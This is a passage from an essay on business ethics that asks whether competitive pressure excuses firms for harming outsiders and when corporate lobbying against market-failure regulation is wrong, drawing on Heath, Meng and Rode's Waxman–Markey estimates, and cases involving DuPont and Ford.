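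Gleeson's answer contains two possible defences, though he was not exactly asking to be excused. The first is that AIB would have lost business by refusing to make the loans. But he also said that refusing would have damaged the bank less than the crash did, so by his own account AIB did not need to make the loans to survive. The second is that nobody at the bank had the insight to see this, which is an appeal to ignorance rather than pressure.

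Ignorance is a weak excuse for a bank that could have known more. The Irish Examiner's *Former AIB chairman 'regrets' part in bank decisions* reports that Gleeson admitted AIB had put too much faith in developers' wealth and relied on inadequate risk systems. According to another *Banking inquiry* report in The Irish Times, AIB's chief credit officer, Kieran Bennett, claimed that he complained in 2007 about how poorly the bank controlled its risks, and that the answer he got was to "suck it up". Without closing its doors, AIB could also have lent less to each developer and given Bennett the staff he wanted. South East Radio's *Former aib chairman 'regrets' his part in decisions taken by the bank* quotes Gleeson as saying that some of the bank's decisions had "made things worse than they need have been".

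His other possible defence is that the loans would have been made anyway, by somebody else.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

A firm can be under pressure from competitors even if they would not do the same harm in its place. In the two-firm game, A's smoke does 4 of damage to outsiders whatever B does, so A would prevent that damage by staying clean. Suppose instead that a customer orders ten units of steel from A, each of which does 20 of damage, and that rivals will make eight of them if A refuses. If the rivals also do 20 of damage a unit, refusing prevents only 40 of the 200. If their furnaces are dirtier and do 25 a unit, refusing prevents nothing, and if they do 30 a unit, refusing adds 40.

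A firm that makes this argument therefore needs evidence about how much its rivals would produce and how cleanly. AIB's competitors might have taken most of its borrowers, but they would have needed more money and had to accept more risk to take all of them.

If the claim is true, it justifies the act rather than merely excusing it, at least for someone who judges acts by their results. The philosopher Kurt Baier, whom Green quotes, wrote that if the bad consequences cannot be avoided, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". Green accepts a version of this reasoning, but his own example shows how it can go wrong. Members of the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe often argued that if they did not cooperate, the Germans would take over and make people suffer even more. Green considers the logic valid but says events usually proved the argument tragically mistaken.

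Ten firms may each truthfully say that the other nine would replace them. By this argument, none of them has a reason to stop, even though they could prevent the damage by stopping together. The argument also does little to answer the people harmed. A man who steals a bicycle still owes it to its owner, even if another thief was waiting behind him. Likewise, the neighbours can still ask A to pay for the damage it causes by making steel, even if somebody else would have made it.

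People seem to behave worse when they think their choice makes no difference. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, participants could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse. Many more took the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave up theirs. One might expect competition between sellers to have the same effect, since each seller can be replaced.

### Does competition weaken a firm's ethics?

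Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, built a model to find out. Each firm chooses a price and a level of ethics, such as how cleanly it produces. Its owners care about profit but also give some weight to the good or harm that the industry does. The model rests on three main assumptions:

- people are consequentialists, so they count two tons of carbon as twice as bad as one;
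- firms can change their prices freely;
- the cost of behaving better is proportional to output.

Let *a* be the firm's level of ethics. For each unit sold, *W*(*a*) is the benefit to society, *c*(*a*) is the cost of production and *φ*(*a*) is the cost to the buyer, which is negative if buyers prefer an ethical product. If *α* is the weight the owners give to social benefit relative to profit, the firm chooses *a* so that

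*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

The firm improves its conduct until the next small improvement costs it and its buyers as much as the owners think that improvement is worth. This point doesn't depend on the number of rivals or on how easily customers can switch between firms. More competition increases the temptation to cut corners to win customers, but it also lowers prices, so each customer is worth less to the firm. Under the three assumptions, these effects cancel exactly. A cartel of identical firms would therefore charge more than competing firms but behave no better.

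Suppose buyers don't care about smoke, and the filter costs 4 a unit and prevents 20 of damage. Owners who give the damage a weight of 0.3 value the filter at 6 a unit and install it, while those who give it a weight of 0.1 value it at 2 and don't. Both comparisons are the same whether steel sells for 60 or 24.

This is consistent with the two-firm game, where both firms pollute because they care only about profit. When a firm goes dirty, it always gains 2 and outsiders lose 4, so owners who gave outsiders' losses more than half the weight they gave their own profit would prefer to stay clean, whatever the other firm did.

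However, they might not be able to afford it, which is the most important limit on the result. Suppose firms with the filter have a unit cost of 24, and their less scrupulous rivals have a unit cost of 20. If competition drives the price down to 20, the cleaner firms lose 4 on every unit. Their owners might accept that for the sake of the neighbours, but few companies can lose money indefinitely. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when firms must at least break even and competition is intense, they all end up with standards close to those of the least ethical profit-making firm. The preferences of customers, workers and investors still affect those standards, but the scruples of the more ethical owners no longer do.

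Fixed prices also change the result. A doctor whose fees are set by an insurer cannot attract patients by charging less, but he can attract them by prescribing opioids or signing sick notes too freely, so more competition makes doctors behave worse. If customers want ethical products, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do, more competition at fixed prices makes sellers behave better. The result can also fail if owners care about doing the right thing regardless of how many people it affects. Competition then makes them behave less ethically if it makes each firm larger, and may make them behave more ethically if it makes each firm smaller.

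The limited experimental evidence is consistent with the model. Bartling and colleagues let sellers set their own prices and choose between a cheap, polluting product and a more expensive clean one. More competition did not make people care less about those affected by the pollution. Arnould and colleagues provide some evidence for the limit. They found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them.

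The model predicts what firms will do and doesn't settle whether they are to blame, but it helps separate good excuses from bad ones. If all the firms in an industry could raise their prices to cover a filter and none of them wants to, the owners' values are a better explanation for the missing filters than competition is. A firm has a much better excuse if it wants to install the filter but its rivals will not.

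### Lower profit and bankruptcy

Even that firm needs to show that the pressure is serious. Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, distinguished between defensive violations, which protect a firm from rivals who break a rule, and offensive violations, which exploit rivals who follow it. In the game, A acts defensively when it pollutes to earn 2 instead of 0, and offensively when it pollutes to earn 5 instead of 3.

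Heath objects that only the firm's state of mind separates defensive from offensive conduct, and that everyone tends to see their own conduct as defensive. If two firms each expect the other to pollute, both will feel entitled to start polluting. Silver and Garofalo try to make the test more objective. They excuse a firm only if a reasonable management team would judge the wrong necessary to avoid a net competitive disadvantage. A firm has no excuse, in their view, if a less unethical strategy would have worked or if it could absorb the disadvantage and stay ahead overall.

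This is an improvement, but it doesn't solve Heath's problem. In the game, both firms face a real disadvantage, since either would earn nothing if it stayed clean alone. So both could reasonably claim an excuse for polluting first, and the outsiders would lose 8 with nobody to blame.

Competitive disadvantage also seems too little to excuse a firm. Silver and Garofalo start from Thomas Hobbes's view that morality cannot require people to make themselves "prey to others" where nobody can rely on anybody else. That argument protects what they call vital interests, and a firm can be at a disadvantage for years without losing those. The profit of 0 in the game might mean a year without a dividend. If the firm also owed its bank 1 in interest and had no reserves, the same 0 would mean default. Only default is much like the situation Hobbes had in mind.

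Even bankruptcy is less like death than the comparison suggests because, as Hughes points out, the owners and employees normally survive it. Silver and Garofalo add that unemployment benefits and other public support protect most people's vital interests, so individual managers can rarely use Hobbes's excuse, although a threat of dismissal might give them a different one. For the company itself to use Hobbes's excuse, it would need vital interests of its own that matter morally, and even most philosophers who think companies can be responsible for wrongdoing don't think they have such interests.

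Firms often fail for reasons that would not excuse them for harming others. About half of new American businesses close within five years. If a steelmaker is about to fail because his rival has a better furnace, nobody thinks he may dump his waste on the neighbours to stay open. It is not obvious why he may do so when his rival's furnace is cheaper to run because it is dirtier. The competition is unfair to him in the second case, but the neighbours are not responsible for that.

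The threat of bankruptcy probably reduces the blame that managers deserve, especially if many people would lose their jobs and the harm is modest, but the threat of lower profit hardly reduces it. The excuse also depends on how serious the damage is, so a threat that would excuse a manager for dirtying people's washing might not excuse him for poisoning them.

Silver and Garofalo also suggest that society may have no standing to blame such firms, because it created the competition and benefits from it. That may be a fair reply to people who enjoy cheap steel, but it is a poor one to a family that lives beside a steelworks and buys no steel.

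### What an excused firm still owes

Silver and Garofalo think that even if competition excused a company morally, the company would remain liable to compensate its victims. If paying in full now would make the company fail, it could pay part now and the rest when business improves.

It also owes them candour. Since the firm is asking for leniency, it should have to show that the pressure is real, and much of the evidence is in its own accounts. A steelmaker who says a filter would ruin him should be willing to disclose what the filter costs, how much smoke he releases and how thin his margin is.

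Next, the firm has to try whatever would reduce the harm without ruining the business. For firms whose rivals break the law, Hughes mentions suing the offender, pressing for stricter enforcement, organising a publicity campaign or boycott, cutting other costs and producing on a smaller scale. Some firms could also persuade customers to pay more for a cleaner product. Hughes accepts that sometimes none of these will work, but a firm that has tried none of them cannot know that it had no choice. If a firm can afford a filter for only one of its two chimneys, it is excused only for the pollution from the other.

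Finally, the firm should support a rule that would remove the pressure. In his 2018 article, Heath allows companies the excuse of competitive pressure only if they have lobbied for a system that would have prevented the wrong. Silver and Garofalo agree that such lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a firm at a competitive disadvantage, so competition rarely excuses a firm for not doing it. It is harder to say whether pressure could ever excuse lobbying *against* such a rule.

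The payoffs in the game show why the condition is reasonable. A firm that pollutes only because its rival does should welcome a common rule, since it would earn 3 instead of 2, but a firm that hopes to earn 5 as the only polluter would not. An honest firm may still oppose a particular bill because it is badly drafted or would cost the firm far more than its rivals, but it can say which rule it would accept.

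## Is it wrong to lobby against rules that correct market failures?

A steelmaker who cannot afford a filter can still keep quiet while a legislature debates a smoke tax. He may earn less if the tax passes, but keeping quiet requires no spending. In Heath's view, a firm that campaigns against such a tax commits a second wrong on top of its pollution.

### Profiting from a failure, then protecting it

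In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath complains that companies consistently lobby against regulations meant to correct market imperfections. In support, he cites the economist William Baumol's 1974 essay *Business Responsibility and Economic Behavior*. The oil industry fought the ban on leaded petrol, and American carmakers lobbied against compulsory seat belts, safety glass, catalytic converters and fuel economy standards. Heath calls this "doubly unethical", because the firms exploited market failures and then spent heavily to entrench them, even when they had little to gain. Under his fifth rule, firms should therefore not oppose rule changes that "have as their goal the correction of a market failure".

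Heath thinks firms may compete because competition benefits other people, and those benefits depend on somebody correcting market failures. Many managers would say that this is the legislature's job. Rauterberg thinks it naive to believe that managers have no obligation when the legislature fails to act, but anyone who does believe it has even more reason not to obstruct the legislature. A steelmaker who tells his neighbours to take their complaints to their representatives, and then pays lobbyists to block any action, leaves them without a remedy. This objection applies to Friedman's executive too, even if he rejects the rest of Heath's theory.

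A firm's lobbying can also do more harm than its smoke. If ten equal firms make the 80 units of steel, each does 160 of damage. If one of them persuades the legislature to reject the smoke tax, all ten keep making too much steel, and the neighbours suffer 400 more damage than they would have under the tax. A firm with clean furnaces that pays for such a campaign commits only the second of Heath's two wrongs, but it may do more damage than a dirty firm that stays out of politics.

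Heath's examples are not equally strong. Lead and exhaust fumes harm people who neither made nor bought the car, so they are clearly external costs. Seat belts mostly protect the people in the car, so to count their absence as a market failure, Heath would probably have to say that buyers did not understand the risk. Fuel economy standards address an external cost, but a carmaker might oppose them and support a fuel tax instead, since a tax also gives people a reason to drive less. That carmaker would not be protecting the market failure. Under Heath's rule as worded, the carmaker would still be acting wrongly, because the rule covers any measure with the right goal, however badly it works.

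### The Waxman–Markey bill

The American climate bill known as Waxman–Markey is a rare case in which the cost of lobbying has been estimated. The bill would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, to cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below it by 2050. The House passed it in summer 2009, but its supporters gave up a year later, a few votes short in the Senate. Meng reports in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 per cent of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010.

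Lobbying records show how much a company spent, but not whether it stood to gain or lose. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated this for a climate bill by comparing companies' share prices with the price of bets on whether the bill would pass, which gave a running estimate of its chances. If a company's shares tended to rise when the bill's chances rose, investors evidently expected the company to gain from it, and if the shares tended to fall, they expected it to lose. Meng and Rode compared these estimates with each company's lobbying spending and interpreted the results with a model in which the two sides compete to change the bill's chances.

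They found that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains. They calculated that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of being enacted by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They put the expected social cost at $60 billion in 2018 dollars. This implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of climate damage, since 13 per cent of 460 is roughly 60. Meng describes the $60 billion as climate damages, so a full account would also have to subtract the cost of cutting emissions.

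The estimate depends heavily on the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbying. Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* notes that the data cover only publicly traded firms, which accounted for about 86 per cent of the spending. Other events hurt the bill, including the rise of the Tea Party and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority. Firms also lobbied on both sides. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reports that some of the highest spenders, such as General Electric, stood to gain from the bill.

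Even so, the study helps to answer a company that says its own contribution made no difference. A company responsible for a hundredth of the estimated effect would have changed the odds by only about an eighth of a percentage point, but it would have added $600 million of expected damage.

### Does competition excuse it?

A firm can defend polluting by saying that its rivals would undercut it if it stopped, but it cannot use that defense for opposing a tax that all of them would have to pay.

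Competition gives each firm a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Suppose defeating a tax would save each of ten firms 10, and the campaign costs 30. If they share the cost, each pays 3. A firm that refuses to join still saves 10 if the other nine win, which leaves it 3 better off than if it had joined. So a firm that declines to lobby can get slightly ahead of its rivals, whereas one that cuts its smoke falls behind. A firm might join because it worries that the campaign will fail without its money, but then it is lobbying because it dislikes the tax, not because competition forces it to.

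Investors can also apply pressure. Rauterberg argues that today's corporate marketplace punishes any ethical conduct that reduces profits, and shareholders might well replace a chief executive who did not lobby against an expensive tax. This pressure may make the executive less blameworthy, but it does little to excuse the company, since on von Kriegstein's view the shareholders have the duty too.

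Steelmakers may still lose from the tax, because they built their works to make 80 units. If buyers take only 60, a quarter of the capacity stands idle until the firms close or convert it. That is a reason to ask for the tax to be phased in, but not to oppose it altogether.

Firms have more of an excuse for lobbying against the tax when they face foreign competitors. If the tax applies only at home and foreign works can supply all the steel buyers want at 20, domestic firms that have to charge 40 will sell nothing. The town will get clean air but lose its steelworks, and the smoke may move to a town abroad. A domestic firm can reasonably oppose the tax in that form. But it could ask the legislature to add a charge of 20 on imported steel whose production causes the same damage. The price would then be 40 for everybody, and buyers would take 60 units. Unlike an ordinary tariff, this charge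 would make importers pay only for the harm done in making their steel.

Unequal compliance costs among domestic firms are usually a weaker excuse for lobbying against a rule. A law might require filters that cost $4 per unit of steel at a modern steelworks and $12 at an old one. Both filters are worth installing if each prevents $20 of damage per unit. The old steelworks will lose customers, but only because its steel costs more when pollution is counted. Its owner has no better complaint than the owner of an inefficient furnace. The complaint would be much stronger if the extra $8 came from pointless paperwork or from a clause that a rival had persuaded legislators to add.

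*Markets, Games, and Lobbying* takes a stricter view. It applies Heath's theory to lobbying in general and concludes that lobbying is impermissible, though conditionally excusable, because it routinely produces market failures and firms often intend it to. This seems too broad. It would count against a steelmaker who lobbies *for* the smoke tax, although Heath's 2018 article excuses firms only if they lobby for such a system.

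### When the rule is worse than the smoke

Heath's opponents can reply that governments fail too. In 1971 the economist George Stigler challenged the idea that regulation exists only to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese recount in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he argued an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became a classic of public choice theory, which treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. On this view, a bill that its sponsors describe as a way to reduce smoke may protect the largest steelmaker from new competitors.

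Hausman (2008), in *Market Failure, Government Failure, and the Hard Problems of Cooperation*, adds that regulations have their own costs and that perfect competition is a poor benchmark. Carden and Horwitz, in *Is Market Failure a Sufficient Condition for Government Intervention?*, similarly say that markets with externalities fail only by comparison with a "blackboard ideal". That goes too far if it is meant to show that smoke is not a problem, since the smoke dirties the neighbours' walls even if no real market could meet the ideal. But it is fair to insist on comparing the real market with the real rule. The essay *Market Failure Theory as Reproach to Government Practice*, from the blog Bet On It, observes that governments rarely adopt the policies that market failure theory recommends. A steelmaker therefore cannot assume that a proposed smoke tax will closely resemble the kind Pigou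 recommended.

In the smoke example, the loss depends heavily on the size of the tax. The losses below are measured against the efficient output of 60 units and leave out the cost of running the tax.

| Proposed tax per unit | Units made | Loss | What a firm may reasonably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 200 | Support a tax |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | Ask for time to adjust, but not oppose it |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | Ask for a lower rate, but prefer this to nothing |
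| 50 | 30 | 450 | Oppose it and propose a better rate |

If the government had to spend more than 200 to collect the tax of 20, having no tax would be better. Heath's wording would forbid firms from opposing the tax even then, so he should replace "have as their goal" with a phrase about a rule's expected effects.

The tax of 30 is the most instructive, because most real bills have faults. Suppose a firm campaigns to lower the rate to 20, but the campaign may sink the whole bill. If it succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves no tax at all, the expected loss is 200(1 − *p*). Accepting the tax of 30 means a certain loss of 50. The campaign is therefore worthwhile only if

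200(1 − *p*) < 50, which means *p* > 3/4.

A firm that is less than three-quarters sure of getting the better tax should accept the worse one. Finding a fault in a bill is easy and does not by itself justify trying to defeat the bill.

Stigler's theory is also a weaker defense of lobbying against regulation than firms might hope. If industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, a rule that an entire industry opposes is unlikely to be one that it obtained, though some other industry may have. And companies often help make regulation bad, as when a steelmaker fills a bill with exemptions and then opposes it because of them.

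### Asking for favours

If a rule's flaws are a reason to oppose it, they are also a reason not to lobby for it. Economists use the term rent seeking for spending resources to gain from political favour instead of producing something of value. Heath tells firms not to seek tariffs. Jaworski (2013), in *An Absurd Tax on our Fellow Citizens*, agrees, but thinks Heath should call the resulting inefficiency a government failure instead of a market failure, because the state causes it.

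Heath and Jaworski disagree partly about the word "market". Heath uses it to identify the kind of transaction that goes wrong, whereas Jaworski, like most economists, uses it to identify who is responsible. Jaworski's usage makes it clearer that officials, as well as managers, have duties here. He proposes a "market and government failures approach", which requires firms to avoid contributing to either kind of failure.

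Jaworski also objects to how the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defined rent seeking, because they made waste part of the definition and so ruled out asking whether rent seeking is ever good for society. Jaworski instead defines rent seeking as seeking profit where political actors decide who gets it. By this definition a firm that campaigns for a smoke tax may be rent seeking too, and whether the campaign is harmful depends on the facts.

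He still favours a general ban with exceptions. A manager who thinks a favour to his company would benefit society has to overcome his own bias, imagine what would happen without the favour, and account for what else the company could have done with the money, such as improving its products. Few managers are likely to do all this well.

Jaworski considers two excuses a manager might give for seeking a favour from officials. The first is that his duty to shareholders requires it. Jaworski replies, as von Kriegstein does, that shareholders cannot authorise what they may not do themselves. The second is that officials are to blame for handing out favours. Jaworski accepts that the officials commit the main wrong, but compares the company to a patient who pressures his doctor for painkillers. He argues that if the bailout of the American bank Goldman Sachs was wasteful, which he assumes only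 for the sake of argument, the bank shares the blame because it lobbied for the bailout.

At the end of his article, Jaworski suggests that the approach might also show when companies are right to break wasteful laws. Permitting this is much riskier than permitting lobbying, because a steelmaker who evades a tax makes a decision for everybody else that lobbying would have left to the legislature.

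William Niskanen, Ford's chief economist, took the ban on favours seriously. According to Koop and Meadowcroft's *Regulation, rent seeking, and business ethics*, Ford was struggling against cheaper Japanese imports in the autumn of 1979 and was considering asking for protection. Niskanen wrote a memo urging the company to keep its historic commitment to free trade. If Ford lobbied at all, he wrote, it should ask the government to remove the tariffs on the steel, engines and other components it imported. He also warned that governments expect something in return for special favours.

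Niskanen thought Ford had misunderstood its own problem. He estimated that Japanese cars explained only an eighth of its lost business, according to Shapiro (2011) in *William A. Niskanen Jr., economist and former Cato Institute chairman, dies*. He blamed the rest on "bad product decisions", since Ford's cars used more fuel than buyers wanted. Ford asked for import quotas anyway and fired him in 1980. The American government later induced Japan to limit its own car exports. *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* describes this as a compromise that broke a deadlock in the cabinet.

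Segal (2011), in *William A. Niskanen, a Blunt Libertarian Economist, Dies at 78*, recalls that the memo compared a common commitment to refrain from special favours with a common commitment to refrain from stealing. In a review of Heath's 2014 book, the philosopher Jason Brennan asks what a firm should do if its rivals don't share this commitment, already receive favours, and will drive it out of business unless it gets one too. He compares the firm to a student graded on a curve whose classmates all cheat with the professor's help. Brennan thinks the firm might be justified in seeking a favour defensively, because this only restores the position it should have had under fair rules.

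The comparison leaves out the taxpayers who pay for the subsidy. If steelmakers who already receive a subsidy of 10 a unit are driving an unsubsidised firm out of business, the firm has a strong case for lobbying to abolish the subsidy. If it asks for the same subsidy instead, taxpayers have to pay for that too, though they have not cheated anybody. When every firm receives 10 a unit, the price of steel also falls to 10, output rises to 90 units, and the loss grows from 200 to 450. Desperation might excuse a firm for asking for the subsidy, as it might excuse other wrongs, but only after the firm has tried to end it.

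### Supporting a rule for the wrong reasons

Companies sometimes support regulation of their own industry, usually expecting to profit from it. The American chemical company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for decades against limits on them. In March 1988 it abruptly called for a complete phase-out. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (2018) attributes this at least partly to the investments DuPont had already made in cleaner substitutes. One of its directors pointed out that regulators were about to eliminate 70 per cent of a $3 billion market, which left "tremendous market potential". DuPont wanted strict international controls so that they would also bind its European rivals. Those rivals kept opposing the controls, but the Montreal Protocol and later treaties ended CFC production.

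The same paper models this behaviour. Two identical firms first decide whether to pay for a clean technology, then lobby over an emissions tax. The government sets the tax by weighing social welfare against political contributions. In some cases one firm becomes clean only because it expects to win a high tax that will take customers from its dirty rival. The lobbying pushes the tax above the level Pigou would have recommended, yet whenever lobbying causes the switch to clean production, society gains overall. Real cases may turn out less well, because the model treats clean production as free of emissions. Still, it shows that a selfish motive need not make support for a rule wrong.

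It is more troubling when a firm looks responsible because it has helped to keep the law weak. de Bettignies and Robinson (2015), in *When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?*, model a firm that can hire employees who care about society as well as their pay. If *W* is such an employee's pay, *S* the total benefit to the firm and the public, and *ρ* the weight the employee gives to that benefit, then the employee values the job at

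*W* + *ρS*.

If an employee would produce a total benefit of *S* in a job where somebody else would produce only *S*₀, the employee will accept a pay cut of up to *ρ*(*S* − *S*₀) to do it. Suppose *ρ* is 0.1, a weak law allows a result worth 1,600, and the employee could raise it to 1,800. The firm can then save up to 20 in wages. If the law already required the better result, the employee would accept no pay cut. So the firm might lobby for a weak law and then profit by behaving better than the law requires.

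In their model, this opportunity can make society better or worse off. When governments are hard to influence, firms waste more on lobbying than their good conduct is worth. When governments are easy to influence, the good conduct may be worth more than the waste, even though the firm helped to create the problem it later reduces. This is a weak defence of the firm, because an efficient law would have made both the lobbying and the voluntary effort unnecessary. BP is one of the real cases that worry de Bettignies and Robinson. The oil company signed a letter to the British prime minister as part of a business group on climate change, but critics later alleged that it had lobbied against compulsory carbon limits in the United States.

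### Four questions for a firm that lobbies

These cases suggest a test that avoids both Heath's ban on opposing any rule with a good goal and the opposite view that every bill is fair game. A firm that wants to support or oppose a rule should ask:

- Is there a real market failure?
- Does the rule correct it at an acceptable cost, compared with what would happen otherwise?
- Are the firm's claims honest?
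- If the firm opposes the rule, does it offer a workable alternative?

Ford's request for quotas clearly fails the test. Buyers who switch to a better small car do not impose an external cost on Ford, so the government had no market failure of that kind to correct. For the same reason, a company that opposes such a quota has no duty to propose an alternative. DuPont's later position is much easier to justify, because CFCs did real damage and an international phase-out was an effective way to stop it. DuPont expected to profit, but that is not an objection to its position. Its support in 1988 does not excuse its decades of earlier lobbying, which must be judged separately by the same test.

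Honesty matters even when the firm is right about the rule. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly supply carefully chosen legislators with policy information, political intelligence and labour, rather than buying votes or changing minds. If so, a legislator may rely on a steelmaker's figures partly because nobody else has offered any. Suppose a filter costs 4 per unit and prevents 20 of damage. If the firm reports the cost as 35, a very good rule requiring it looks wasteful, and a conscientious legislator may vote against it. A firm can also mislead by publishing the number of jobs at risk while withholding its smoke measurements.

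A firm's alternative must address the same harm and have a realistic chance of becoming law. Otherwise a company could oppose every national limit on carbon by calling for a worldwide carbon price that it never expects to pay. The firm must also keep supporting its alternative after a flawed bill is defeated, or it has simply opposed regulation. In 2015 six large European oil and gas companies called for a carbon price in an open letter to the United Nations. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* points out that such a price would have moved customers from coal to their gas. That motive does not count against them, but their sincerity depends on whether they also supported the carbon prices that legislators actually proposed.

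Companies that expected to lose from Waxman–Markey had a serious alternative to defeating it. emLab, the research group at Santa Barbara where Meng works, reports that giving free permits to carefully chosen firms could have raised the bill's chances. Under a fixed limit on emissions, free permits change who pays but need not increase the damage. A company that asked for free permits and then supported the bill would have behaved much better than one that paid to defeat it, even though it may seem unfair to compensate companies for giving up something they should not have been doing.

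The test's weakness is that each firm applies it to itself, and most will find that the rules they dislike cost too much. Heath's flat ban leaves less room for self-deception. A firm that claims an exception should therefore publish the estimates behind it, including those that hurt its case, and ask whether it would accept the same argument from another industry. It should also apply the test to any trade association it pays to lobby for it, because otherwise it could avoid the duty by joining one. Even when a firm has a good case against a bill, how much it may spend on making that case depends on how much political influence companies should have in a democracy.

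## Does democracy limit or protect corporate lobbying?

A firm with an excellent case against a bill can still have too much say in whether it passes. If ten steelmakers hire fifty lobbyists and the town beside them can't afford any, something may be wrong even if the legislature makes the right decision. But if legislators wrote a law on steelmaking without consulting any steelmakers, it would probably be a bad law.

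### Why legislators listen to firms

Néron (2015), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, begins with a strong presumption in favour of corporate political activity, which includes lobbying and spending on elections. People may form groups to press their views on the government, and a company is arguably one such group. James Madison also thought that competing interests would keep each other in check.

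Firms also know things that legislators need to know. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano warned that a society whose large business sector had no voice would be "dangerously uninformed about itself". Néron goes further, arguing that firms have a duty to help regulators correct market failures in their own industry. One of his examples is olive oil, which sellers often dilute with soybean or hazelnut oil. In 2006–07, a third of the European olive oil sold in Canada was adulterated. Few buyers can taste the difference, so regulators who want better labels and tests need help from producers.

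People affected by a law also have a claim to be heard, even if they have nothing new to tell the legislature. A smoke tax that idles a quarter of the country's steelworks will put some steelworkers out of work. But their company may represent them badly, for instance by lobbying for a lower tax when they would rather have money for retraining.

These are good reasons to listen to firms, but they don't justify unlimited lobbying. A legislator can learn what a filter costs from one honest submission, and many more lobbyists are unlikely to add much.

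### Political equality

The most common objection to corporate political activity is that it gives some people far more influence than others. Néron draws here on the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls. Rawls held that everyone should have a fair opportunity to influence elections, whatever their social or economic position.

Suppose the smoke tax would cost ten steelmakers 10 each and spare the town 400 of damage, spread evenly over 1,200 households. The town has four times as much at stake as the firms. But each household would save only about 0.33, so none has much reason to pay for a campaign, while each steelmaker might have enough reason to. The legislature will then hear mostly from the steelmakers.

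It is harder to show how much this changes what legislators do. Lyon's *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility* cites randomised field experiments in which money bought access to politicians, but politicians who grant access may not vote as the donor wants. Some political scientists think Americans donate to campaigns mainly for the satisfaction of taking part, rather than as an investment. Néron concedes that, if they are right, the worry about equality is partly misguided.

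Miguel Alzola of Fordham University tries to avoid this dependence on effects. According to Social Science Space's *The Ethics of Corporate Political Spending* (2013), he raises six objections to the standard arguments for and against business involvement in politics. In his view, the wrong has little to do with social consequences. He thinks the American system of lobbying and campaign finance violates the principles of political equality and consent, and that firms that take advantage of this system help to undermine democracy.

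Someone who votes twice wrongs the other voters even if his candidate would have won anyway. If corporate spending is similar, a company cannot defend itself by saying that its money made no difference or that the bill it helped defeat was bad. Alzola also thinks firms undermine democracy within the company. Many Americans own shares through retirement funds they cannot easily leave, and nobody asks them which campaigns their companies should support.

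The comparison with voting twice is imperfect, because anyone may legally lobby. It is also hard to distinguish good campaigns from bad ones without considering their consequences. DuPont had far more influence than an ordinary citizen when it called for an end to CFCs, yet few people would wish it had kept quiet. Political inequality probably counts against such campaigns, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

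Companies aren't the only powerful participants in politics either. In Santa Clara University's *Interviewing Eugene Volokh*, the legal scholar argues that anyone who thinks money distorts democracy must apply the objection equally to unions, nonprofits, wealthy individuals and the media. This is fair, and a consistent egalitarian can accept it. Limits on companies alone would achieve less than one might hope, because the people who run them also donate. Néron cites Adam Bonica's finding that at least 83 per cent of a sample of Fortune 500 executives and directors had personally made political donations.

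### Is a company a citizen?

One can also criticise a firm that lobbies for being a bad citizen. Theorists of corporate citizenship accept that firms may take part in politics, but want them to put the common good ahead of their private interests.

Néron finds this appealing but vague. People in a free society disagree about what the common good is, and a steelmaker who meets ministers in private may persuade himself that the common good requires cheap steel. The word "citizen" may also encourage companies to claim the same political standing as people. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote* argues that this claim leads to votes for companies. Most liberal theorists think that everyone subject to the law is entitled to vote, so if companies really are moral agents subject to the law, they should have a vote too.

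Most readers will take that as a reason to reject one of the premises. Tourists have to obey the law but cannot vote, so being subject to the law may not be enough to entitle someone to a vote. We can also hold companies to moral duties without treating them as agents in their own right. Von Kriegstein, for example, assigns the duties to the shareholders, who already have votes as individuals.

### A licence with limits

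Néron's own objection builds on Heath's argument that firms may harm their rivals only under certain conditions. Néron calls this permission a licence and adds that it applies only within the market and its rules. Firms therefore cannot assume that they may compete just as hard to influence the rules themselves.

He borrows an example from Daniel Finn in which universities in the northern United States ask the college sports association to make every ice hockey team train outdoors on natural ice. Teams from warmer states would lose their practice rinks, and the north would dominate the sport again. Finn thinks the request would be wrong even if the northern universities had the votes to pass it, because they may try to win under the rules but not by changing the rules to suit themselves.

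On this view, firms may not use political influence to create or preserve market failures, and they have a duty to support rules that make markets efficient. Néron would also hold most corporate speech to the standards of truth for advertising, which are higher than those for political speech. Nike claimed free speech protection when it was sued over an allegedly deceptive public relations campaign, but Néron would treat the campaign as advertising.

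The argument has a gap, because ordinary people may pursue their own interests in politics without any special licence. A homeowner who campaigns for a lower property tax does nothing wrong. So the steelmaker's lobbying isn't wrong merely because his licence covers only the market. He differs from the homeowner because he justifies ruining his rivals by the benefits of a properly functioning market, and then pays to stop the legislature from making it function properly.

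Understood this way, the licence limits only some of a firm's political activity. It still allows a firm to oppose a rule that would do more harm than the market failure it corrects. It also barely applies to Apple's and Google's donations to opponents of Proposition 8, a 2008 ballot measure against gay marriage in California. Néron regards the donations as permissible but admits that his theory may not provide the best reasons for them.

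### What the law protects

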